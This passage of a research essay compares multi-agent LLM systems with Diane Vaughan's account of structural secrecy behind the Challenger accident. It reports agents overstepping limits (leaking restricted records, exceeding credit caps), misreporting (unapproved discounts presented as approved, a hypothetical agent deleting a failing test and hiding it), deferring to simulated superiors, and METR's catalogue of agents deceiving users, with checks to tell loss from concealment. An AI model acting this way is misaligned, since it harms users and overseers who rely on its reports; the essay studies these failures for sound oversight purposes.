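Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler. This divided the task, so agents could find different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took another method.

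Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports that the compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the compiler's code and likened it to "a competent textbook implementation". His review is evidence about the compiler's quality, but Carlini did not give a single agent the same budget, so we can't tell whether the team did better. Yan adds that such demonstrations have a simple, checkable measure of success, which most real software lacks.

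All these accounts come from companies that sell agents or the models behind them, and the companies choose what to publish. Anthropic's 90.2% comes from a private test, and the company doesn't give the scores of either system it compared. It also doesn't say how many developers wasted months on elaborate teams of agents or how many succeeded. Few firms write about the projects they abandoned, so company accounts can show that a problem occurs but not how often.

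### The same budget for one agent and for a team

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used the same tools and instructions throughout and matched the total number of reasoning tokens. The table compares the average scores of two kinds of team with a single agent's. The differences are relative, so the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis appears as +80.8%.

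| Task | One agent's score | Team with an orchestrator | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Teams of peers that debated one another did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all tasks and designs, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

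The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The multi-agent team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall, although only the crafting job was necessary.

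Teams also had fewer reasoning tokens per turn. On the same budget, a team with an orchestrator took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. That budget averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so the results may not apply to jobs that take hours.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule matched 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks, but it is only a loose guide. In office tasks, peer teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%, while in command-line tasks, teams with an orchestrator did worse than a single agent that scored only 34.4%. In the regression behind the rule, the term for shrinking gains is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the data coming from only six benchmarks.

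### Why messages can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do better. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context of a single agent, and *M* the messages that a team makes from that context. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the text it came from, so an ideal reader of the full context would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

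Real models aren't ideal readers, however, and a model that reads long contexts poorly might do better with a good summary. The inequality also applies only when the messages come from text the single agent has. It doesn't cover subagents that search the web separately and read pages a single agent would never have reached, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on multi-hop questions, in which one has to find one fact in order to look for the next. They set the same limit on thinking tokens for a single agent and for five kinds of team. These are average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions:

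| Token limit | One agent | Chain of steps | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Best of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team could reason usefully. With 1,000, the single agent led by at least three points. With 10,000, three of the team designs had almost caught up, but the chain was still about four points behind. Of the team designs, the chain works most like a single agent, except that it passes its intermediate results on as messages, so this gap is the best estimate here of how much the messages lower the score.

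Multi-agent systems sometimes did better than a single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and a single agent 41.9%. Telling the single agent to analyze the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

Some of the chain's errors were plain losses of information. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake on nine of the 72 questions that only the chain got right.

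Tran and Kiela also damaged the context to see when a team would do better. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the chain overtook the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The experiment used just one small model, and an ordinary working history is more likely to contain irrelevant text than random words, so the results give only limited support for using a team to handle a cluttered context.

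### Which work to divide

Searches suit multiple agents when the parts are independent and there is more to read than fits in one context. Anthropic's example is research on market trends in Asia and in Europe, which two agents can do without consulting each other. Planning, writing and testing the same software feature should stay with one agent, because each step depends on the reasons behind the previous one. Anthropic's general advice is to divide work by the context it needs rather than by type of task.

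Several agents could search different dealers' websites for the minibus. But the choice of bus depends on its price, tax, weight and delivery date together, so one agent should have all of these and the club's conditions. A single agent doing the whole job would have had both the weight and the insurer's limit, though it could still have overlooked them or lost the tax note when it compacted its history.

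The lost field names in AppSci-Bench and most of Shen and colleagues' comparisons on ethics also favor one context for closely connected work.

Even when a job divides well, more agents use more tokens in total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, on app-building tasks, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. These figures measure token use, so they don't show that eight agents build better apps than one.

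### Longer contexts and stronger models

Single agents now handle long histories better, which weakens one reason for using a team. Anthropic says that compaction lets a single agent keep working over much longer jobs, and it expects that the point at which a team becomes worthwhile will keep moving as models improve. When Tran and Kiela tested successive versions of Gemini without a token limit, both the single agent and the chain improved, but the chain never gained a consistent lead.

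A larger context window doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the information in it. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed in a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context, but the agents lost track of the goal and repeated themselves.

Multi-agent systems also work better with stronger models. Yan reports that models have become better at summarizing their context for others. Cognition had tried letting a small, fast model ask a stronger one for advice, but the small model was poor at judging when to ask and what to ask. The arrangement worked much better between leading Claude and GPT models. In Carlini's project, the results depended on the model as well as the number of agents. Opus 4.5 had produced a working compiler that couldn't handle large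 real projects, and Opus 4.6 was the first to produce one that could compile Linux.

The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiment were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their 45% threshold may not hold for the models of late 2026. Yan expects newer models to communicate better, but Yan's April 2026 list of unsolved problems still included how a subagent can report a discovery that should change what the other agents are doing.

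## What did Diane Vaughan mean by structural secrecy?

Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy while studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission's report gave the impression that NASA managers had ignored warnings and broken the agency's rules to stay on schedule. Vaughan at first shared this view but came to reject it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the way NASA divided and reviewed its work had kept people from recognizing the danger, although nobody had set out to hide it.

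### The seals and the launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, with the second there in case the first failed. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but some boosters came back with eroded rings years before 1986.

In January 1985, a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three nights of exceptional cold. During the launch, hot gas eroded the first ring in a joint and reached the second, blackening the putty between them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the later loss of another shuttle, engineers realized that they needed data on how cold affected the rings. But collecting it had low priority because the erosion was within the range they had seen before, the second ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

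A year later, on the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold forecast by telephone. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately, and a senior vice president told the managers to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." The managers voted without the engineers and reversed the company's advice. At liftoff it was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The O-rings failed to seal a joint, and hot gas burned through the wall of the booster.

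### Hidden without a cover-up

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes examining three of the most controversial rule violations and finding that all three actions had followed NASA's rules. For example, after serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it before every later flight. Commission members thought he had ignored a ban on flying. But at NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before each launch, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review.

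In Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), structural secrecy is the way an organization's structure, and its relations with its regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace." She contrasts this with individual secrecy, in which people deliberately hide information. Structural secrecy would remain even if honest managers replaced dishonest ones.

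As Vaughan points out, everyone involved knew that the O-rings kept eroding. But the organizational structure hid how serious the erosion was by affecting both what information reached people and how they interpreted what they knew.

An organization can have structural secrecy and deliberate concealment at the same time. Vaughan used "structural secrecy" alongside "organizational misconduct" in the title of a 1986 conference paper, before she found that NASA's managers had followed the rules. Evidence of a cover-up at NASA would therefore weaken her account of the accident, but it wouldn't show that structural secrecy was absent.

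### Specialists, summaries, paperwork and regulators

People in a large organization mostly can't see what other groups are doing, and when they can, they may lack the knowledge to judge it. Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings at four levels where people from outside the booster team attacked its analysis, looking for flaws. But they had not inspected the boosters or done the calculations, so they could challenge only what the team presented. The team repeatedly defended its position with numbers, and senior officials accepted that the risk was tolerable.

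Specialization also kept people quiet on the night before the launch. Some engineers with relevant information said nothing because O-rings weren't their field, they hadn't worked on them recently, or they assumed that others had better data. Distance made this worse, because people at each site knew only what happened there and what they heard on the call. Neither NASA nor Thiokol brought all the participants together afterward, and many were surprised years later by what they read in Vaughan's draft.

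Summaries left out the engineers' doubts. At the lowest level of the review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data or the ambiguity. A senior official could learn that the engineers considered the joints an acceptable risk, but not how much they had disagreed before concluding this.

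NASA tried to prevent such losses by sending out all the risk assessments in advance. Vaughan argues that rules like this can backfire by giving people more paper than they can read. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same official rating for the consequences of failure as the boosters, so the rating did little to make the boosters stand out. (She gives the total number of parts as 60 million in 1998 and as 60,000 in 2004, but either would overwhelm a reviewer.) A manager on the booster project told her, "We were just getting buried under all this stuff." Senior officials therefore relied on spoken briefings from the teams whose work they were supposed to be checking.

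Safety regulators also depended on what NASA's engineers told them. Outside regulators were independent of NASA, but they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if the engineers had already defined it as serious. The engineers had classified the O-rings as an acceptable risk. NASA had also cut its own safety staff, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call the night before the launch.

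Vaughan's earlier article on these regulators, *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), gives two reasons for their weakness. NASA and its contractors were autonomous, which made it hard for outsiders to discover and investigate hazards. NASA and Congress also depended on each other, which undercut the outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's efforts to make NASA comply. Of the two, only autonomy kept the regulators from knowing about hazards. In a 1985 report, for example, the panel told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle, but it could not make NASA do so.

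Vaughan found that the presidential commission had suffered from structural secrecy too. It had only three months, so its members relied on staff investigators, who conducted 160 interviews and briefed them on what to pursue. Information lost its context as it passed to the commissioners. For instance, the commission reported that a NASA engineer named Leon Ray had called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. Ray had actually written that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and had listed several changes that would solve the problem. He later joined the team that made those changes.

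### Why the booster team accepted the damage

Structural secrecy can't explain why the booster team itself misjudged the danger, since the team had the damaged rings and all the test results. Vaughan explained that misjudgment with the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have treated as a warning. When O-rings first came back damaged, the engineers saw a possible danger. They analyzed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate that much, and recommended flying. The next successful flight seemed to confirm their decision, which became the standard for judging later damage. Through a series of such small steps, the team came to accept much more damage than it had at first.

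Three factors kept this process going, and each answers a different question:

| Factor | Question it answers | What happened at NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Production of culture | How did the team come to see the damage as acceptable? | Damage came and went, engineers found a separate local cause each time, and earlier decisions became precedents |
| Culture of production | Why did the team keep flying despite growing doubts? | Engineers were used to balancing safety against cost and schedule, and following every procedure reassured them |
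| Structural secrecy | Why did nobody outside the team step in? | Reviewers and regulators relied on the team's own assessment |

The culture of production influenced what people worried about. One booster manager told Vaughan he had spent far more time on parachutes than on joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings." By then he and his colleagues believed the joints were safe enough, so he was not knowingly trading lives for money.

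### A warning given and overruled

The testimony of Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, is the most difficult to reconcile with this account. After reading Vaughan's draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had warned in a 1985 memo of "catastrophe" if NASA and Thiokol didn't fix the joints.

Vaughan answers that "catastrophe" was an official category at NASA, and engineers used the word so routinely that it had lost its emotional force. So Boisjoly was stating the known consequence of a failure, and his readers did not take the memo as a strong warning. She adds that both he and Ray had agreed before the teleconference that the boosters were an acceptable risk. Her account may explain why the memo alarmed so few people, but it doesn't show that Boisjoly meant it as routine.

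Vaughan doesn't really rebut the complaint that her account treats people as puppets, and she describes her own explanation as deterministic. But elsewhere she argues that people might have prevented both shuttle accidents, because the causes were systematic rather than random.

Secrecy explains little about the final decision, because the managers who made it had just heard the engineers' objections. Vaughan's explanation is that managers and engineers both followed NASA's usual standards for an argument, which required numbers. Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness", and admitted, "I had no data to quantify it." The engineers lacked data partly because NASA had already accepted the erosion and had not made tests a priority. They also had to show that night that it was unsafe to fly, whereas they normally had to show that it was safe.

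The sociologist Charles Perrow, reviewing the research on Challenger in an afterword to a later edition of *Normal Accidents*, objected that this kind of explanation underrates power. The events of that night partly support the objection, since the managers voted and the engineers did not. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Thiokol engineers who still objected later testified that management's authority had intimidated them.

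Vaughan's account includes power, but she places most of it with the White House and Congress, which cut NASA's budget and made efficiency the measure of its success. This pressure affected both managers and engineers. She also found that the engineers were not always powerless, since the booster engineers who opposed the launch had once started a two-month delay. The commission had exaggerated the split between managers and engineers because it heard from only seven of the 15 working engineers on the call, all of them opponents of the launch.

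These points weaken the picture of reckless managers and helpless engineers, but they don't explain why the managers' judgment prevailed once the two sides disagreed. Perrow's emphasis on power seems necessary to explain that. Structural secrecy better explains why so many earlier flights went ahead unchallenged.

Boisjoly was the only person Vaughan had interviewed who objected to her draft. This lends her interpretation some support, but the others included NASA managers, who had good reason to welcome a book that cleared them of misconduct.

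### What the Columbia inquiry made of her account

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that the conditions behind the Challenger accident were returning. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch and made a hole in its heat protection. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

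The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted much of Vaughan's explanation. It cited her book, used the phrase "normalization of deviance", and found that NASA's decisions about foam followed the same pattern as its decisions about O-rings. Its chapter comparing the two accidents doesn't use the term "structural secrecy", but it describes much the same thing: senior managers depended on engineers below them for analysis, and information was lost as it moved up through the reviews.

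The foam strike was a clear example. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which they applied to an impact 400 times outside its tested limits. They reported that the result was incomplete and uncertain. A manager then condensed their presentation into a short spoken briefing for the team in charge of the mission, and the briefing omitted the uncertainties. The engineers still wanted photographs of the wing, but their presentation had not included the slide about this.

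The board's agreement with Vaughan is not entirely independent, because she testified before it and then joined its staff. Still, its evidence about Columbia came from a new investigation that drew on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews.

The board also gave power a larger role than Vaughan had, concluding that people's positions at NASA determined how much weight their information carried. An influential expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles helped convince managers that the foam was harmless, though he lacked the expertise to assess damage to the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material. Engineers with less standing had to produce numbers. Safety representatives attended the meetings this time, but they only listened and agreed.

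The board also held that individuals are always responsible for their actions, even when the explanation is organizational, but that NASA could not solve its problems simply by replacing people.

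## Where does structural secrecy describe agent systems, and where does it not?

Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger accident requires an organization that divides its work, shortens reports as they move up, and depends on the people doing the work for evidence about it. The explanation holds even if nobody at NASA lied. Many multi-agent systems have all three features, and their agents lose facts without being told to hide them.

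A missing fact is evidence of structural secrecy only if the arrangement of the work is the reason it was missed, which means that a competent agent in the same position would probably have missed it too. The club's overweight minibus nearly meets this test, because no agent had both the bus's weight and the insurer's limit. The first-year costs don't meet it, because the writer had the five-year requirement and failed to act on it.

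### Three mechanisms that carry over

| Mechanism | At NASA | In agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Divided work narrows what each member considers | Outside reviewers could challenge only what the booster team presented | Agents with narrow jobs ignored ethical limits that a single agent on the same model kept |
| Summaries lose doubts and warnings | A two-page presentation replaced thick packages of charts | Summaries of programming sessions dropped 6.2% of requested features but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone |
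| Reviewers depend on those they review | Outside regulators heard about a problem only if engineers had defined it as serious | With some steps hidden, reviewers approved 41.3% of the bad runs they had rejected with the full trace |

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, provide further evidence from five simulated company workflows, each run with ten models. In one workflow, agents pass along news of a discount that the company has not approved. In one run of this workflow, a finance manager said in a meeting that they personally leaned toward an 18% discount. A later summary left out that this was a personal view. The customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved.

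Across 150 runs of this workflow, 38 final emails misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. The error usually began after the first summary. Only 2.1% of first summaries got the status of the decision wrong, compared with 28.7% of the database entries that followed. Ma and colleagues had an auditing agent read 100 of the MAST traces, and it repeatedly found a similar pattern, in which one agent treated as fact something another agent had been unsure about. The briefing on Columbia's damaged wing failed in the same way, by presenting the engineers' conclusion without their doubts.

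In another workflow, five service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each can give a limited credit without approval, and the company caps the total. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, which could happen without any agent exceeding its own limit. The agents had a tool for looking up earlier payments, but they used it less often under stronger pressure to perform. The division of work made this failure possible, but a more careful agent could have prevented it.

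### A lost fact can be put back

Vaughan had to work out from documents and interviews what people at NASA had known. Nobody could repeat the teleconference with better data on cold O-rings to see whether the managers would decide differently. A researcher studying agents can often run this kind of test by adding a missing fact back to a saved context and running the model again.

This makes structural secrecy easier to test in agents than in people. The effect of one missing fact is

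$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{fact restored}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{replayed unchanged})$$

The second term is needed because a model can give different answers to the same text. Sheshanarayana and Goli's reviewers corrected some of their failures just by judging the same incomplete view again. Without the unchanged replay, a researcher would wrongly attribute such recoveries to the record.

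Researchers can replay a run only if someone has kept the trace and lets them use it. Cemri and colleagues could not include Manus, a commercial agent platform, in MAST because such platforms may not reveal full traces or even which model they use. Agents owned by other companies pose the same problem.

### Copies of one model

NASA's specialists differed in training and vocabulary. The presidential commission misread "launch constraint" because the term had a particular meaning at NASA. Agents that run on the same model have the same training, so they should be less likely to misread one another's terms. But shared training doesn't help when a fact is missing. The groups in HiddenBench ran on one model and still failed to pool their facts.

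Agents built on the same or similar models also share training, so they can make the same mistake and seem to confirm one another, which Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls "monoculture collapse". Specialists with different training are less likely to have this problem. If three reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

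Using models from different companies may not solve this. Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options and both models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models.

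Structural secrecy doesn't describe this failure well, because every reviewer may have all the evidence and misread it in the same way. The failure is closer to what happened within the booster team, whose members could all examine the damaged rings and came to agree that the damage was acceptable.

### Habits without memory

At NASA, each successful flight with damaged O-rings became a reason to accept more damage on the next. An agent that starts every task with an empty history can't become used to a danger in this way unless something outside the agent carries the habit from one task to the next.

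Stored precedents could make exceptions seem normal to agents. When Sun and colleagues had handoffs cite a similar past case, more than a third of the handoffs weakened the requirement, though these were single episodes and don't show a gradual drift. A shared store that keeps each exception could supply such precedents to every later agent. Long jobs also lose rules because each compaction starts from the last summary. But compaction removes the rule from the text, whereas NASA's engineers still knew about the erosion and had stopped finding it alarming.

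The people who run the agents can also have this habit. Willison (2025) recommends an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's normalization of deviance to AI. Willison already worried that nobody would take prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads) seriously until it caused obvious economic harm. Even if its agents remember nothing, a company could therefore drift toward danger by giving them a little more freedom after each month without an accident.

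### No careers and no informal contacts

Thiokol's managers could affect their engineers' careers, and some engineers testified that management's authority had intimidated them. An agent has no job to lose, so it might report bad news more freely.

Agents can still defer to power. In another workflow from Ma and colleagues, a reviewer agent investigates an incident that the company caused, while a simulated colleague blames an outside vendor. The reviewer's report wrongly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern and in 20.0% when the colleague was a vice president with power over the reviewer. With the vice president, reviewers also opened fewer of the records that showed the real cause.

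A follow-up with 48 runs tested the colleague's title and power over the reviewer separately. Errors were 25 percentage points more common when the colleague had that power, but the title alone did not increase them. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, agents show some of the deference seen at NASA without the fear that explained it there, perhaps because they learned from text written by people who defer to their superiors.

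Structure probably matters more for agents than for people because agents lack informal contacts. An engineer can hear about a problem over lunch or call a friend at another site. An agent has only the messages, files and tools that its software provides, so it usually can't learn a fact that no official channel carries.

### Silence when a channel is open

Sometimes agents can ask for information they lack but don't. Ma and colleagues tested a system in which one agent relays a request to a specialist agent that has access to confidential records. The specialist could ask what the requester was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. Restricted information reached an unauthorized requester in 70 of them. In the personnel version of the test, agents never disclosed anyone's pay, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs.

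Structure doesn't adequately explain this, because it gave the agents a way to ask. The engineers on NASA's teleconference could also have spoken up, but Vaughan traced some of their silence to the way NASA divided its work. The agents' problem usually seems to be that they don't recognize what information they or others lack. Telling the agents in HiddenBench that they might have different facts helped only moderately.

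Ma and colleagues stopped the leaks by changing the workflow to send the requester's permissions along with the request. In 20 new runs, no restricted information leaked and the requester always got a response. A structural change can therefore make up for an agent's failure to ask, but that doesn't prove the original structure caused the failure.

The auditing agent in EAIR also gets the company documents that were available during the run, including ones that no agent opened, so it can tell whether the agents lacked the evidence or ignored it.

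### Is the structure at fault, or the model?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to eliminate all failures in MAST. Citing Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, they argue that an organization of capable people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. They also cite research on high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents, as evidence that good design can prevent such failures. Perrow, by contrast, held that accidents in some complex systems are unavoidable however well people manage them.

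Cemri and colleagues' experiment supports only part of their argument. Redesigning ChatDev raised its success rate with the same model, which shows that structure matters. But they did not test whether better models alone would be enough, which would have required improving the model while keeping the structure fixed. ChatDev still failed most of its tasks after the redesign, so the new structure was not enough either. They accept that reliable systems may need both kinds of improvement, including models with better "social reasoning".

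Other experiments changed either the structure or the model while keeping the other fixed:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a direct link between two agents | Models | 19% to 27% of failed runs succeeded | Zhou and colleagues |
| Used hierarchies instead of one agent | Models | Actions reserved for the user rose from 0.4% to 11.7% of tasks | Xu and colleagues |
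| Replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-4o | MetaGPT's design | Failures labeled as system design fell by 39% | Cemri and colleagues |
| Replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 | Consultancy team's design | Ethics gap with a single agent shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 | Shen and colleagues |
| Tried ten models | Workflow for reviewing contracts | Work bypassed the reviewer with the relevant policy in 16.7% to 91.7% of runs | Ma and colleagues |

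The labels can be misleading. Changing the model reduced failures in the design category by 39%, even though MetaGPT's design was the same in both sets of runs.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 teams and found that size and layout made little difference. Teams with fewer agents instructed to ignore ethics scored higher on ethics. This is evidence that the agents' behavior matters more than how the team is organized. But the comparison included only teams, so it doesn't measure the effect of the larger structural change from one agent to many, which was strong with Opus 4.1.

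Model quality isn't a single scale either. No model was safest in all five of Ma and colleagues' workflows, and a model's rank in one workflow poorly predicted its rank in another. One model disclosed restricted information in only 11.1% of runs but bypassed the right contract reviewer in 87.5%. A company that replaces its model to fix one failure could make another more common.

Repairing the five workflows was more reliable. After the repairs, the original failures appeared in 3 of 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. These runs used a single model setup, so they don't show that the repairs would work equally well with all ten models. The auditing agent also reported 30 other problems, some of which were ordinary operational faults.

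Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, makes the strongest case for structure, arguing that designers should assume agents are unreliable and get reliable results by controlling what each one sees. In Waites's system for writing documents, one agent drafts, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The third agent cannot look at the sources, whereas a human reviewer might break a rule against doing so. This partial view is meant as a safeguard, because a reader who doesn't know the sources may notice more easily when a draft is unclear or incomplete.

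Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. In one task that was impossible to do honestly, the system went from inventing content to refusing and suggesting alternatives over five rounds. Waites calls these observations rather than controlled experiments, and the system drafted the paper about itself under Waites's direction. The checking agent could read the sources, so the 52% figure supports giving a checker access to evidence. To show that hiding the sources helps the third agent, Waites would need to compare it with one that could read them.

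The conjecture is most convincing for facts that never reach an agent, since a better model can't use text it doesn't have. It is weaker for lost history, ignored evidence and unasked questions, where changing the model has made a large difference. Even when a fact is missing, a better model might recognize that it needs the fact and ask for it.

### Loss or concealment?

Suppose a programming agent deletes a failing test and doesn't mention it in its summary to the orchestrator. The deletion may have dropped out of the agent's context, the summary may have been too short to include it, or the agent may have concealed the deletion. The orchestrator sees the same summary in each case.

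There seems to be no established way to tell these explanations apart in a team of agents, but a saved trace allows three useful checks:

1. Look for the deletion in the agent's context at the moment it wrote the summary. If compaction had already removed it, the agent could not have reported it.
2. Run the agent again from that moment with a longer limit, and then with a direct question about deleted tests. If it now reports the deletion, the limit or the brief probably caused the omission.
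3. Run it again with deletions that break an instruction and others that don't. If it consistently reports the harmless ones and leaves out the forbidden ones, concealment becomes more likely.

The third check needs care, because ordinary summaries also drop prohibitions more often than requested features. The reasoning models in the discussions Mansuri and colleagues studied tended to withhold evidence against their own answers, but this doesn't establish that they meant to mislead anyone. If an agent repeatedly denied the deletion when asked about it directly, that would be stronger evidence of intent.

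Agents sometimes conceal what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases, outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25, the agent exceeded its task and deceived the user to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

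That last finding partly reflects how METR collected the cases. An agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. The catalogue also doesn't show how common concealment is compared with ordinary information loss. Reid and colleagues judged in July 2025 that most risks to organizations came from agents that weren't capable enough, rather than from strategic deception, but they warned that this could change as models improved.

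Structural loss and concealment can also occur together. If an orchestrator expects short summaries and never opens a trace, an agent can hide a deletion just by leaving it out of its summary. Longer reports and spot checks of the traces would help whether an omission was deliberate or not, so a company can adopt them without first determining an agent's intent.

### What the person at the top sees

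A person who uses a team of agents usually gets the final output. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that the person can observe the individual agents only partly or indirectly. The person is then in much the same position as the senior NASA official with a two-page presentation. For example, the sports club's volunteer sees a price of £41,000 and a reviewer's approval, but no sign that there was ever a note about tax.

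Agreement among agents can make this worse. Gradient Institute warns that when similar models all make the same mistake, a person watching them sees several agents check the work and reach the same confident answer. It recommends treating unanimous agreement on an unclear or unfamiliar question as a possible warning sign.

People may also stop looking closely. Reid and colleagues describe automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a system too much because it is usually right. They also describe how people gradually lose skills when they no longer do the work themselves. In one of their examples, a project manager has an agent make technical design decisions and judges the proposals by their cost and schedule. The manager lacks the engineering background to recognize a security problem, even if the report describes it. In its 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science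 and Resources, Gradient Institute adds that agents can overwhelm human oversight before anyone has time to intervene.

Giving the person every trace would repeat NASA's mistake of sending out more paper than people could read. A short report with links to the evidence seems more useful. When the auditing agent in EAIR had to cite the steps behind each problem, 80 of its 81 findings pointed to steps that existed in the record. When the same model was simply asked for a written report, 42 of its 87 findings did. A citation to a real step gives the person a specific place to check, though it doesn't prove that the finding is right.

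### Are agents like employees?

Several groups have compared agent systems with human organizations, mostly without using Vaughan's term. Shen and colleagues write that their teams' failures resemble those of human organizations, where information barriers and conflicting local incentives cause trouble among well-meaning people. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) says its design follows the principles of high-reliability organizations, including deference to expertise, which the system implements by combining several agents' opinions. This is a weak substitute if the agents share a model, because a vote among similar models doesn't identify which of them has relevant expertise.

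Xian and colleagues compare a company with an agent system feature by feature. In a company, managers set the goals, and a contract helps determine an employee's incentives. In an agent system, users or providers set the goals, and a reward function determines an agent's incentives. They conclude that the two are "fundamentally different", partly because agents have no bodies or human experience and don't consistently keep to their assigned roles in long conversations. They still recommend borrowing principles from organizations, provided that engineers adapt them to how agents behave.

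In its report for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Gradient Institute cautions that terms such as "negotiating" and "colluding" describe what agents' behavior looks like and don't imply human understanding or intent. This caution applies less to "structural secrecy" than to "colluding", because Vaughan defined structural secrecy without reference to anyone's intent.

Reid and colleagues think clear roles, permissions and oversight may help with agents as they do with employees, but they stress that agents, unlike employees, are not accountable for their actions. A manager can hold an employee responsible for leaving a warning out of a report, but when an agent leaves one out, the responsibility belongs to the people who chose the model, designed the handoffs and decided how much of the work to check.
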